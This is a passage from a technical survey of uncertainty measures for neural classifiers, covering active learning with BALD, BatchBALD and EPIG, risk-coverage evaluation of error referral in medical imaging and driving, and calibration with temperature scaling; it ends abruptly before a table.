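An image's contribution to the joint score can only shrink as the batch grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the finished batch has at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible joint score. The number of label combinations grows quickly, reaching ten billion for ten images and ten classes, so Kirsch and colleagues compute the entropy exactly for about the first four images and estimate it from 10,000 random combinations for later ones.

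They tested the method on a version of MNIST that contained every training image three times, with a little noise added to each copy. Choosing ten images per round, BALD did worse than random choice, and the variation ratio was about level with it. With more copies, BALD got steadily worse:

| Extra copies of each image | BALD: labels for 90% accuracy | BatchBALD: labels for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
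| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

Exact copies are an artificial test, though frames from one video or slices from one body scan are nearly copies. BALD can also fail on data without copies. On a set of handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes, it did no better than random choice, even with five images per round, because it neglected some of the classes. BatchBALD did better than both BALD and random choice on this set.

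Redundancy may hurt BALD more than it hurts the variation ratio. Cao and Tsang added 10,000 repeated images to a pool of house-number photos. Average accuracy over the run fell from 85% to 77% with BALD, but only from 85% to 83% with the mean-probability ratio.

BatchBALD's joint score, like any mutual information computed from T samples, can't exceed log₂ T bits, however many images are in the batch. The limit is 3.32 bits for ten samples and 6.64 for a hundred. Once the labels of the chosen images would be enough to identify the right sample, each further image adds almost nothing to the score, and noise determines which is chosen next. This may partly explain why larger batches did worse in Cao and Tsang's tests. On MNIST, BatchBALD's average accuracy was 86% with batches of 10, 83% with 40 and 79% with 100.

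### Information about the inputs that matter

Even a varied batch can be a waste of money if it teaches the model about images it will never meet. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that BALD takes no account of which inputs are common. They propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a candidate's label y would reveal about the label y* of a random input x* from the test distribution:

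$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\big[\,I(y;\,y^* \mid x, x^*)\,\big]$$

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to MacKay, who described it in 1992 as the mean marginal information gain.

Scan X from the earlier example has sampled tumour probabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and an unusual scan W has 1, 0, 1 and 0. Both have a BALD score of 1 bit. If the samples for a typical scan in the hospital are also 1, 1, 0 and 0, a label for X would settle the typical scan as well, so X has an EPIG of 1 bit. Either label for W would rule out two of the samples, but the other two would still be evenly split on the typical scan, so W has an EPIG of zero.

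EPIG can use the same dropout samples as BALD, plus samples for a set of unlabelled inputs that represent the test distribution. It is related to expected error reduction but takes less compute because it needs no retraining. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it led to better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models. However, it requires a team to know roughly which inputs the system will receive. It also scores candidates one at a time, so choosing those with the highest scores can fill a batch with near-copies, as it can with BALD.

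### Recent comparisons with random choice

Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch. Today teams usually start from a large pretrained model, which already has useful features and may gain less from carefully chosen labels. The skin-lesion study and a test by Beluch and colleagues on retinal photographs were early exceptions that used pretrained models. Beluch and colleagues' ensemble started from ImageNet weights and reached an AUROC of 0.983 with 21,000 chosen images, compared with 0.965 with random ones.

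Recent results are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The selection rule picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then filtered the answer pairs by the gap in their reward scores. It struggled to improve on random pairs at the same budget. The rule differs from the three measures but is based on the same hope that uncertain examples teach the most.

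*When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) reported a similar result with much simpler models, committees of decision trees that predicted the formation energy of materials unlike those in the training data. Labelling the materials on which the committee disagreed most was no better than labelling at random, and sometimes worse.

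When uncertainty helps, the gains can be small. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random choice ended at 61.9% accuracy, BALD at 62.8%, BatchBALD at 63.1% and least confidence (the mean-probability ratio) at 63.4%. BADGE, which selects images that are both uncertain and different from one another, reached 64.6%. Adding variety mattered more here than choosing between BALD and the variation ratio.

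Benchmarks may also overstate how well uncertainty scores work. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) mentions a recent benchmark in which least confidence was the best method for images, but argues that such methods benefit disproportionately from well-tuned training settings. A team with few labels can't tune its settings as well, because tuning also requires labelled data. Choosing some images at random is one simple way to rely less on the scores. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) combines random and confidence-based selection, and reports consistent improvements both when training from scratch and when using DINOv2, a pretrained image model.

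None of these recent studies compares all three measures with random choice on the same pretrained model, so it is unclear whether the threefold reduction in labels on MNIST would also hold for pretrained models.

### When one scoring is enough

Nearly all the successes above depended on rescoring the pool after every round, as the 2017 experiment did a hundred times. This isn't possible when the examples to label are all chosen in a single pass.

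The ImageNet experiment by Beluch and colleagues comes closest to testing a single large selection. They trained an ensemble on 40,000 random images and then used the vote ratio to choose 40,000 more. Accuracy was 25.7%, the same as with 80,000 random images. The chosen images gave higher accuracy only in later rounds, with 49.4% against 47.0% at 280,000 images. The first selection may have been close to random, because the vote ratio has at most five levels with five networks, and networks that get only 15% of images right probably disagree about most of the pool.

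Scoring the pool once is therefore most likely to be enough when the model is already fairly accurate and the batch is small compared with the number of distinct hard cases in the pool. Any of the three measures is then a reasonable choice, provided the team removes near-duplicates first. For a batch of ten or twenty images, BatchBALD can account for overlap between images using the same sampled predictions, without retraining. For 500 images, its score would reach the log₂ T limit long before the batch was full, so the team would do better to choose different kinds of image, or to label 100 at a time and retrain in between. If the first model is weak, it is safest to choose the first batch at random.

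## Experiments on catching errors in familiar data

Referral needs its own experiments because an image worth labelling isn't always one the system has misread. Researchers usually take test inputs from the same source as the training data, have the system classify them, and check whether the wrong answers have the highest uncertainty scores. In theory, the mean-probability variation ratio should work best for this if all errors are equally serious. Mutual information is at a disadvantage because it excludes the uncertainty that all the samples share. Experimental results mostly fit the theory, although the measures often perform similarly, and one ordinary run of the network sometimes works as well as a hundred sampled ones.

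### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a system classifies ten scans and gets three wrong. We sort the scans by their mean-probability ratio, most certain first, and accept the system's answers one at a time. The risk is the share of wrong answers among those accepted so far.

| Scans answered | Ratio of the scan just added | Its answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | right | 10% | 0% |
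| 2 | 0.02 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.03 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.05 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.08 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.12 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.20 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.30 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.38 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. A threshold of 0.1 on the ratio gives 50% coverage and 20% risk. The ten risks average 15%. A perfect ranking, with the three errors last, would average 6%, and a random order would average 30%. Many papers plot accuracy instead of risk and report the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is 85% here.

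The average depends heavily on the most certain inputs. If the wrong scan in fourth place moved to first, the average risk would rise from 15% to 34%, which is worse than random order. The curve wouldn't change from 40% coverage upwards. Researchers who average over all coverages can therefore prefer a different measure from those who average over only the upper half.

The area also depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier. A system that misreads 5% of scans and refers cases at random has an average risk of 5%, well below 15%, even though its referrals are useless. AUROC is less affected by overall accuracy because it compares wrong answers with right ones. In the table it is 0.76, since the wrong scan has the higher ratio in 16 of the 21 pairs of a wrong scan and a right one.

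### Three losses on one dataset

Hofman and colleagues, who proved that the best ranking uses the total uncertainty for the loss that counts, tested this on a dataset of land patches. A random forest of 20 decision trees predicted the type of woodland on each patch from map data, and each tree's class probabilities served as one sample. They ranked 10,000 test patches by each measure and computed the average loss over all coverages, so lower is better:

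| Ranking measure | Errors | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-probability variation ratio | 0.204 | 0.942 | 0.356 |
| Brier total | 0.217 | 0.915 | 0.358 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.234 | 0.916 | 0.368 |
| Expected entropy | 0.243 | 0.938 | 0.376 |
| Zero-one epistemic part | 0.233 | 1.047 | 0.391 |
| Brier epistemic part | 0.266 | 1.053 | 0.412 |
| Mutual information | 0.276 | 1.047 | 0.417 |

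The choice of measure matters here for a team that counts errors. The average risk was 20.4% with the variation ratio, 23.4% with predictive entropy and 27.6% with mutual information, and each figure varied by about one percentage point or less over three runs. Matching the measure to the loss made no visible difference for log loss or Brier loss. Predictive entropy and the Brier total tied on log loss, and the variation ratio and the Brier total tied on Brier loss.

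The three signals ranked in the same order for errors on a second dataset, of poker hands. The variation ratio averaged 15.6%, entropy 17.1% and mutual information 22.4%. The first two figures varied by 1.5 points between runs, so their order is less certain than on the land patches.

Mutual information may have done badly on the land patches because the trees were at most five levels deep. A tree that shallow probably groups several types of woodland together and gives them similar probabilities. When all 20 trees split their probability across the same classes in the same way, an error is likely but mutual information is close to zero, as it was for input A, whose four samples were identical.

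### Which network gives the answer

Mutual information does better on photographs. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on four sets of small images. They also varied which prediction the system gives as its answer, which most comparisons keep fixed. An ensemble normally answers with its mean prediction, but a team might already use one network and run the other nine only to check it.

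The table gives the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, in percent, for coverages of 50% and above. Higher is better, and the figures vary by about 0.1 between runs.

| Ranking measure | One network answers | The mean prediction answers |
|---|---|---|
| That network's own entropy | 87.50 | 89.20 |
| Expected entropy | 87.95 | 90.11 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 |
| Predictive entropy | 88.12 | 90.23 |
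| Cross-entropy from that network to the ensemble | 88.24 | 89.46 |
| Cross-entropy from the mean to the ensemble | 88.22 | 90.30 |

The last two measures start from the prediction q that they are meant to check and compare it with every member of the ensemble:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C} q(c)\,\log_2 p_t(c)$$

Suppose the network in use gives a tumour a probability of 0.9. If the other networks also give 0.9, its cross-entropy with each of them is 0.47 bits, the same as its own entropy. If they all give 0.3, the cross-entropy rises to 1.61 bits, while the network's own entropy stays at 0.47.

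In each column, the best measure is the one based on the prediction the system gives. Schweighofer and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the measures' AUROC for detecting errors, and concluded that the measure should match the predicting model. For a system that answers with dropout off, this principle also supports the version of the vote ratio that counts the dropout samples that contradict the original network.

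The practical gain is small when the system already answers with the ensemble's mean prediction. Cross-entropy then improves on predictive entropy by 0.07 points, and predictive entropy improves on mutual information by 0.16 points, or 16 fewer errors per 10,000 answers. These photographs probably contain little label noise, so an image that makes one network unsure tends to make the ten networks disagree as well. The experiment didn't include either version of the variation ratio.

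### Ranking errors by disagreement alone

Mutual information is only one way to measure how much samples differ. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed six measures of disagreement from the same samples, so that differences in the classifier couldn't affect the result. They tested the measures on finding cancer in lymph-node tissue, distinguishing six kinds of ship, and classifying CIFAR-10 images.

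Two of the measures resemble ones from the land-patch experiment. Label-wise variance sums the variances of the class probabilities, which gives the Brier epistemic part. Wasserstein distance measures how far the samples lie from a central prediction. For the tumour scan with samples of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the median is 0.7 and the average distance from it is 0.2.

Three other measures are set-based, meaning they keep only the lowest and highest probability of each class and treat every value in between as possible. With two classes, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of that range, which is 0.6 for the tumour scan. The entropy difference is the highest entropy within the range minus the lowest, which is 0.53 bits for this scan.

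The areas under the accuracy–rejection curve are averages over six ways of generating samples and ten training runs of each:

| Measure | Lymph nodes | Ships | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.9602 | 0.9887 | 0.9807 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.9625 | 0.9899 | 0.9815 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9633 | 0.9904 | 0.9823 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.9633 | 0.9903 | 0.9822 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9633 | 0.9901 | 0.9819 |
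| Entropy difference | 0.9594 | 0.9848 | 0.9764 |

Wasserstein distance beat mutual information on every dataset. The gaps were at most 0.3 percentage points, but on ships and CIFAR-10 they were statistically significant for all six sampling methods. The entropy difference, which the distilled student described earlier uses as its disagreement score, came last throughout. It can be the same for very different probability ranges. With two classes, for example, ranges of 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 1 both give 1 bit.

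Wang and colleagues suggest that Wasserstein distance captures the spread of the samples more directly. Another likely reason is that mutual information gives extra weight to changes in probability near 0 and 1, where an error is unlikely, while Wasserstein distance weights changes of the same size equally everywhere. The results on the land patches fit this explanation, since the Brier epistemic part ranked errors slightly better than mutual information and the zero-one part did better still.

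Dropout was far less reliable than an ensemble on the lymph nodes. With ten dropout samples, the area for mutual information averaged 0.904 across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.129. Ensembles of five networks averaged 0.974, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The large variation with dropout suggests that some dropout networks trained badly, in which case the score isn't the main cause. On ships the two methods were much closer, at 0.991 for dropout and 0.996 for the ensemble.

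### Does sampling beat one softmax score?

Sampling takes more computation than one ordinary run, so it is worth using only if it improves on the uncertainty score from that run. Results can improve because the mean prediction is right more often or because the remaining errors are ranked better.

In the results from Schweighofer and colleagues, most of the ensemble's benefit comes from more accurate answers, and the rest from better ranking. A single network ranked by its own entropy had an area of 87.50, and the full ensemble ranked by predictive entropy had 90.23, a gain of 2.73 points. We can split this gain roughly by replacing the single network's answers with the ensemble's and then replacing the ranking, in which case the answers account for 1.70 points and the ranking for 1.03. In the opposite order, the answers account for 2.11 and the ranking for 0.62.

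A larger and more recent comparison has the single network close behind the ensemble and ahead of dropout. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested 23 methods on CIFAR-10 and many of them on ImageNet. They ranked images by total uncertainty, which for the sampling methods is predictive entropy, and averaged accuracy over all coverages:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
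| Single network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| DropConnect, 100 runs | 0.919 | 0.991 |
| Ten heads on a shared trunk | 0.902 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.997 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble cut the average risk from 7.3% to 6.5%. It needed ten runs per image and about 25 hours of training, compared with 3 hours for a single network. Dropout raised the risk to 7.9%, even with a hundred runs. DropConnect, a variant that switches off individual weights instead of whole units, did slightly worse than dropout on ImageNet and slightly better on CIFAR-10. The ten heads did worst of the six methods on ImageNet, perhaps because they all depend on the same features.

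The table doesn't show whether a worse ranking caused dropout's result. Hofman, Damke and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5. Training a network with half its units switched off can lower its accuracy, which would reduce the area even if the ranking were just as good.

Temperature scaling gives cleaner evidence about ranking. It divides a trained network's scores by a constant before the softmax, which leaves the top class unchanged, but the ImageNet area still fell from 0.927 to 0.914. If both rows use equally trained networks, the whole drop comes from a change in how the images are ranked by uncertainty. Dividing the scores by a positive constant can't change that ranking when there are only two classes, but with a thousand it changes how much the many unlikely classes contribute to the entropy. The drop is larger than the ensemble's advantage over the single network, so a team should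 compare a few ways of scoring one softmax vector before drawing more samples.

### Referring retinal photographs

Dropout had the opposite result on a medical benchmark. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and specialists diagnose it from photographs of the back of the eye. Leibig and colleagues had shown in 2017 that the variance of dropout samples was useful for choosing which photographs to refer. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) extended that work into a benchmark with 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images. The network had to detect sight-threatening disease, which was present in 19% of the test images.

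They referred the images with the highest predictive entropy and measured accuracy, in percent, on the rest:

| Method | No referrals | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| Single network, dropout off | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Ensemble | 84.6 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 |

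With half the images referred, the single network would misread about 3,700 of the remaining 26,788, and dropout would misread about 2,300. The comparison is unusually fair because both rows come from the same trained networks and differ only in whether dropout stays on at prediction time. Accuracy was almost the same before any referrals, so nearly all of the gain must come from a better ranking.

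Filos and colleagues ranked the images by predictive entropy, which depends only on the mean prediction. Dropout's advantage must therefore come from averaging 100 predictions, which moved the probabilities of misclassified images closer to 0.5 than the single run did. Filos and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to epistemic uncertainty, which a single network can't capture.

The single network's result is also surprisingly weak. After referring half the images, it was only 1.3 points more accurate than with random referral, whereas single networks in the photograph experiments ranked their errors much better than chance. Something about this network or its training may have pushed its ordinary outputs towards 0 and 1. The researchers gave the rarer class more weight during training, which distorts the probabilities, but they did this for both methods. The benchmark shows that dropout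 can help when the softmax score is poor, but not how often the softmax score is that poor.

The workload would be heavy, since dropout referred 26,788 images to avoid about 6,000 errors, or between four and five images for each error caught. The study was also retrospective. The specialists had graded every photograph beforehand, nobody acted on a referral, and the results don't count any mistakes a doctor might make on the referred images.

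### Lesions and arteries

To mark lesions in a brain scan, a network must classify every voxel, the three-dimensional version of a pixel. In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, Nair, Precup and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do this on scans of 1,064 patients from clinical trials. They compared predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance of ten dropout samples with a variance that the network learned to predict directly. This study was also retrospective, since human annotators had already corrected the reference lesion masks.

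Because doctors count lesions rather than voxels, the researchers combined the voxel uncertainties within each lesion by adding their logarithms. Removing just the most uncertain 2% of lesions improved detection among the rest, with every measure and at every setting they tried. Nearly all the benefit came from small lesions of 3 to 10 voxels, which made up 40% of the total. For larger lesions, filtering slightly lowered performance, because the network made few mistakes on them and the filter removed correct detections.

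The four measures ranked lesions in almost the same order, so they removed the same ones once each had a suitable threshold. Nair and colleagues suggest that the measures may add no new information to the dropout samples. Another possible reason is that they scored each lesion by summing the logarithms of its voxels' uncertainties. The logarithm of an uncertainty below 1 is negative, so every extra voxel makes a lesion look more certain. A lesion of 5 voxels with an uncertainty of 0.1 each scores −11.5, while one of 50 voxels with an uncertainty of 0.5 each scores −34.7 and so counts as more certain, even though each of its voxels is less certain. All four measures therefore depend strongly on lesion size, and would rank lesions similarly even if they differed at the level of voxels. The voxel maps did differ, with entropy and mutual information marking the edges of lesions more strongly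 than sample variance.

Camarasa, Bos and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation*, which compared the measures voxel by voxel. They had a network mark the wall and inner channel of the carotid artery on MRI scans, and repeated the analysis for 144 combinations of training settings. They sorted the voxels by dropout uncertainty and checked how well the order matched the errors. Predictive entropy and mutual information, computed over all the classes, both beat four alternatives. Two of these computed a measure of spread separately for each class and averaged the results, and the other two measured how much the sampled probabilities of different classes overlapped.

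The order changed when they scored one class at a time against all the others. Entropy then beat mutual information, as well as class-by-class entropy and variance. Chow's rule would predict this, because with two classes predictive entropy gives the same ranking as the mean-probability ratio.

### Steering a simulated car

Driving leaves less time for sampling. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, trained a network to turn the view from a car's front camera into a steering angle. One version predicted the angle as a number. Another was a classifier that divided the range from −25 to +25 degrees into 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide. For every frame, they ran the classifier 128 times with dropout and steered by the class that came out on top most often. An ordinary desktop computer could do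 this at the simulator's six frames per second.

Michelmore and colleagues computed the variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information from the same runs. The variation ratio suits this system better than it suits most others, because the system also uses the majority vote as its answer. They then checked whether uncertainty was higher on frames where a person judged the predicted angle unsafe, and whether it rose before a crash. In preliminary results, uncertainty changed significantly up to five seconds before crashes, and they singled out mutual information as a promising warning signal.

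None of the three measures accounts for how close neighbouring classes are in angle. If half the runs choose 5 degrees and half choose 5.25, the vote ratio is 0.5, although the car would be equally safe with either. It is also 0.5 if the runs split between −20 and +20 degrees, where the choice decides whether the car stays on the road. Predictive entropy and mutual information also depend on the class probabilities and not on the distance between classes. The variance of the sampled angles would distinguish the two cases.

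The crash result may not carry over to familiar data. The network learned from recordings of normal driving, which probably included few views from a car about to leave the road. Mutual information may have risen because the view was unfamiliar, and detecting unfamiliar views is a different task from finding mistakes on ordinary frames.

### Errors that every sample shares

In the retinal benchmark, dropout misclassified about 8,300 images, and 28% of those errors were in the half of the images with the lowest uncertainty. Some of these may be the grader's labeling mistakes, since a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a confident error. In other cases, nearly every dropout sample probably agreed on the wrong answer.

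An uncertainty measure computed from sampled predictions can't catch such errors, because it gives two inputs the same score whenever their samples are the same. Suppose every sample gives a tumour a probability of 0.01 on each of 900 scans, and 18 of the scans do show a tumour. For every scan, the vote ratio and mutual information are zero, the mean-probability ratio is 0.01 and predictive entropy is 0.08 bits, so no threshold can separate the 18 from the rest. The system can either answer all 900 with a risk of 2% or refer them all, so a hospital that wants a risk of 1% can't reach it by lowering the threshold.

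More samples of the same kind don't help, because the extra ones agree with the rest. If five networks each misread 10% of scans and their errors were independent, all five would misread the same scan only once in 100,000. In practice they learn from the same images and labels, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If most of the healthy scans in the training set came from one machine, all five networks might learn to treat that machine's image quality as a sign of health. They would then label a tumour patient's scan from that machine as healthy with high confidence.

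A hospital can still estimate how common these errors are by asking radiologists to read a random sample of the scans the system accepted. If they find no errors in 300 scans, the error rate among accepted scans is below 1% with 95% confidence.

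## Calibration and the setting of a threshold

A random check of accepted scans shows a hospital how many errors its threshold lets through, but only once the system is in use. To choose the threshold beforehand, the hospital has to know how likely an error is at a given score. The risk–coverage curve and the AUROC don't provide this information, because they depend only on the order of the inputs. Squaring every mean-probability ratio, for example, changes neither the order nor the AUROC. But a scan with a 10% chance of error now scores 0.01, and a system that still refers everything above 0.1 will accept scans with error chances of up to 32%. Any increasing rescaling of a score can change the chance of error at a given cutoff in this way without changing the ranking.

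### Scores that can be read as an error rate

If the mean prediction is calibrated for its top class, the system misclassifies 20% of inputs with a mean-probability ratio of 0.2. The average ratio of the accepted inputs is then a forecast of their error rate, and a team can use Chow's rule to set the threshold from its costs. The ratios of the ten scans in the risk–coverage table add up to 1.64 expected errors, but the system made three. Ten scans are too few to show miscalibration, but the same proportional gap over 10,000 scans would mean that the ratios were only about half as large as they should be, even if they ranked the errors well.

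Entropy does not directly give the chance of error, even when the probabilities are perfect. With ten classes, a predictive entropy of 1 bit is compatible with any chance of error from about 13% to 50%, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. Mutual information is a worse guide, since it is zero for input A, where the answer is wrong half the time. A team that uses either score has to set its cutoff from labelled data, by sorting held-out inputs by score and counting the errors at each level. The exception is entropy with two classes, where a formula links it to the variation ratio and 0.47 bits always corresponds to a 10% chance of error.

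Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019) proposed treating entropy as an error rate in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*. They divide entropy by its maximum, log₂ C, where C is the number of classes, and call the result calibrated if, for example, inputs with a score of 0.2 are wrong 20% of the time. A system can fail this definition even when its predicted probabilities are accurate. A two-class system that predicts 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has a normalised entropy of 0.47 but an error rate of 10%.

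A system that satisfied the definition would be wrong on 47% of those inputs, so it would be badly overconfident. In *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020), the same researchers conceded that entropy, unlike confidence in the top class, doesn't naturally match the error rate.

### What a temperature does to each measure

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for probabilities on the wrong scale. Engineers choose its constant divisor, τ, to give the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data. For sampled predictions they can apply it to every sample, which amounts to raising the probabilities to a power and making them sum to one again:

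$$p_t^{(\tau)}(c) = \frac{p_t(c)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{k} p_t(k)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens each sample's class probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so each sample's vote and the vote variation ratio stay the same. Temperature therefore can't correct a vote ratio that is on the wrong scale. With five networks, however, the ratio has at most five levels, so a small table of the held-out error rate at each level is enough to calibrate it.

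The other measures do change. Here are inputs A (four identical, undecided samples) and B (two confident camps) at several temperatures:

| | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote ratio, A / B | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Mean-probability ratio, A / B | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy (bits), A / B | 1.51 / 1.47 | 1.36 / 1.24 | 1.10 / 1.03 | 0 / 1 |
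| Mutual information (bits), A / B | 0 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.67 | 0 / 0.97 | 0 / 1 |

As τ approaches zero, each sample puts all its probability on its top class. Mutual information and predictive entropy then both become the entropy of the votes, which is 1 bit for B's even split. The mean-probability ratio becomes the vote ratio. A cutoff of 0.3 bits on mutual information flags B at τ = 1 but accepts it at τ = 2, so a team that recalibrates its network has to set its cutoffs again.

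Changing the temperature can also change rankings. Predictive entropy ranks A above B until the temperature falls a little below 0.4, when the order reverses. For a single probability vector, a reversal requires at least three classes, but two are enough when several samples are averaged. Suppose four samples all give one scan a tumour probability of 0.7, while another scan gets 0.99 from three samples and 0.01 from the fourth. Their variation ratios are 0.30 and 0.26 at τ = 1, but 0.16 and 0.25 at τ = 0.5, so the second scan becomes the more uncertain one.

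Temperature scaling can even change the predicted class. Laves and colleagues write that scaling leaves accuracy intact because it preserves the top class, but this holds for each sample and not always for their average. For example, if three samples give a tumour probability of 0.55 and two give 0.1, the mean is 0.37 and the system reports no tumour. Scaling each sample with τ = 0.1 raises the mean to 0.53, and the system reports a tumour. That temperature is extreme, and in practice few answers are likely to change.

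### Recalibrating dropout and ensembles

The standard yardstick is the expected calibration error. It groups test inputs by the confidence of the prediction, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Laves and colleagues measured it, in percentage points, for ordinary networks and for 25 dropout samples, before and after fitting one temperature:

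| Dataset and network | Dropout off | Dropout on | Dropout off, rescaled | Dropout on, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.95 | 8.41 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 29.63 | 24.62 | 3.50 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 30.62 | 23.98 | 6.10 | 2.89 |

A confidence that is 24 points too high is useless for Chow's rule. Dropout sampling alone barely reduced the calibration error. Temperature scaling removed most of it with or without dropout, and the two together did best. On CIFAR-10, the normalised entropy still had an error of 5.27 points after rescaling, although the probabilities were off by only 0.47 points. We should expect this if entropy isn't an error rate.

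Ensembles have the opposite problem. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed that averaging makes predictions less confident, which helps overconfident networks and harms calibrated ones. For two classes, they measured overconfidence as the actual squared error minus the squared error that the classifier expects from its own probabilities:

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big]$$

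Here y is 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise. A calibrated classifier has a score of zero. An ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores minus twice the average variance of their predictions. If every member is calibrated and any two of them differ, the ensemble must be underconfident, and its underconfidence grows with their disagreement.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached a similar conclusion by considering accuracy. An ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average. So if the members and the ensemble were all calibrated over the same groups of inputs, the ensemble couldn't be more accurate than its members are on average either, and there would be little point in training it.

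Rahaman and Thiery's results on CIFAR-100 show how large the effect can be:

| Predictions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 13.2 |
| Ensemble, rescaled after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 |

In the fourth row, carefully calibrating every network left the ensemble worse calibrated than if the networks had been left alone. The ensemble was right 78% of the time, but its average confidence was roughly 65%, so a hospital using it would refer many scans that the ensemble should have answered.

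The remedy is to fit one temperature to the ensemble's own predictions. Whether it is applied before or after averaging seems to matter much less. Rahaman and Thiery found the two about equal and preferred rescaling afterwards because it is simpler. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports a slight advantage for rescaling first in most cases. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, also found the two orders comparable. They confirmed on images, molecules, tables and news articles that one shared temperature is preferable to one per member, though the gains were often modest and a shared temperature sometimes made calibration worse for the molecules. The main exception is *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), where plain averaging was more reliable than any temperature,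 and rescaling first did strikingly badly on a dataset of crack paths.

The order of averaging and rescaling affects which measures remain valid. Rescaling after averaging keeps the ensemble's answers unchanged, but it adjusts only the mean prediction. If a team then subtracts the old expected entropy from the new predictive entropy, the result can be negative, which is impossible for mutual information. For input A at τ = 0.5, it would be −0.26 bits. A team that wants mutual information from the recalibrated model has to rescale the samples.

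### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

All of this requires labels, though for a while disagreement between networks seemed able to replace them. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds and counted how often the two predicted different classes on unlabelled test images. Two networks that each err on 10% of images could disagree on from 0% (if they make the same errors) to 20% (if they have no errors in common). The trained pairs disagreed on about as many images as either network got wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had seen this in 2020 with networks trained on separate data, where it is less surprising.

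Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to the calibration of votes. If 80% of a very large number of trained networks vote for a tumour on each of 1,000 scans, and the vote shares are calibrated, then 800 of those scans show a tumour.

1. Two networks picked at random disagree on a scan with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, so they disagree on 320 scans on average.
2. One network picked at random misses 20% of the 800 tumours, which is 160 errors, and raises a false alarm on 80% of the 200 healthy scans, which is another 160. That is also 320.

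The same holds at every vote share, so it holds for the whole test set. It needn't hold for any single scan, and Nakkiran and Bansal found many images where disagreement was higher or lower than error. A system can therefore use the result to estimate the error rate of a batch, but not to choose which scans to refer.

For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the figures were:

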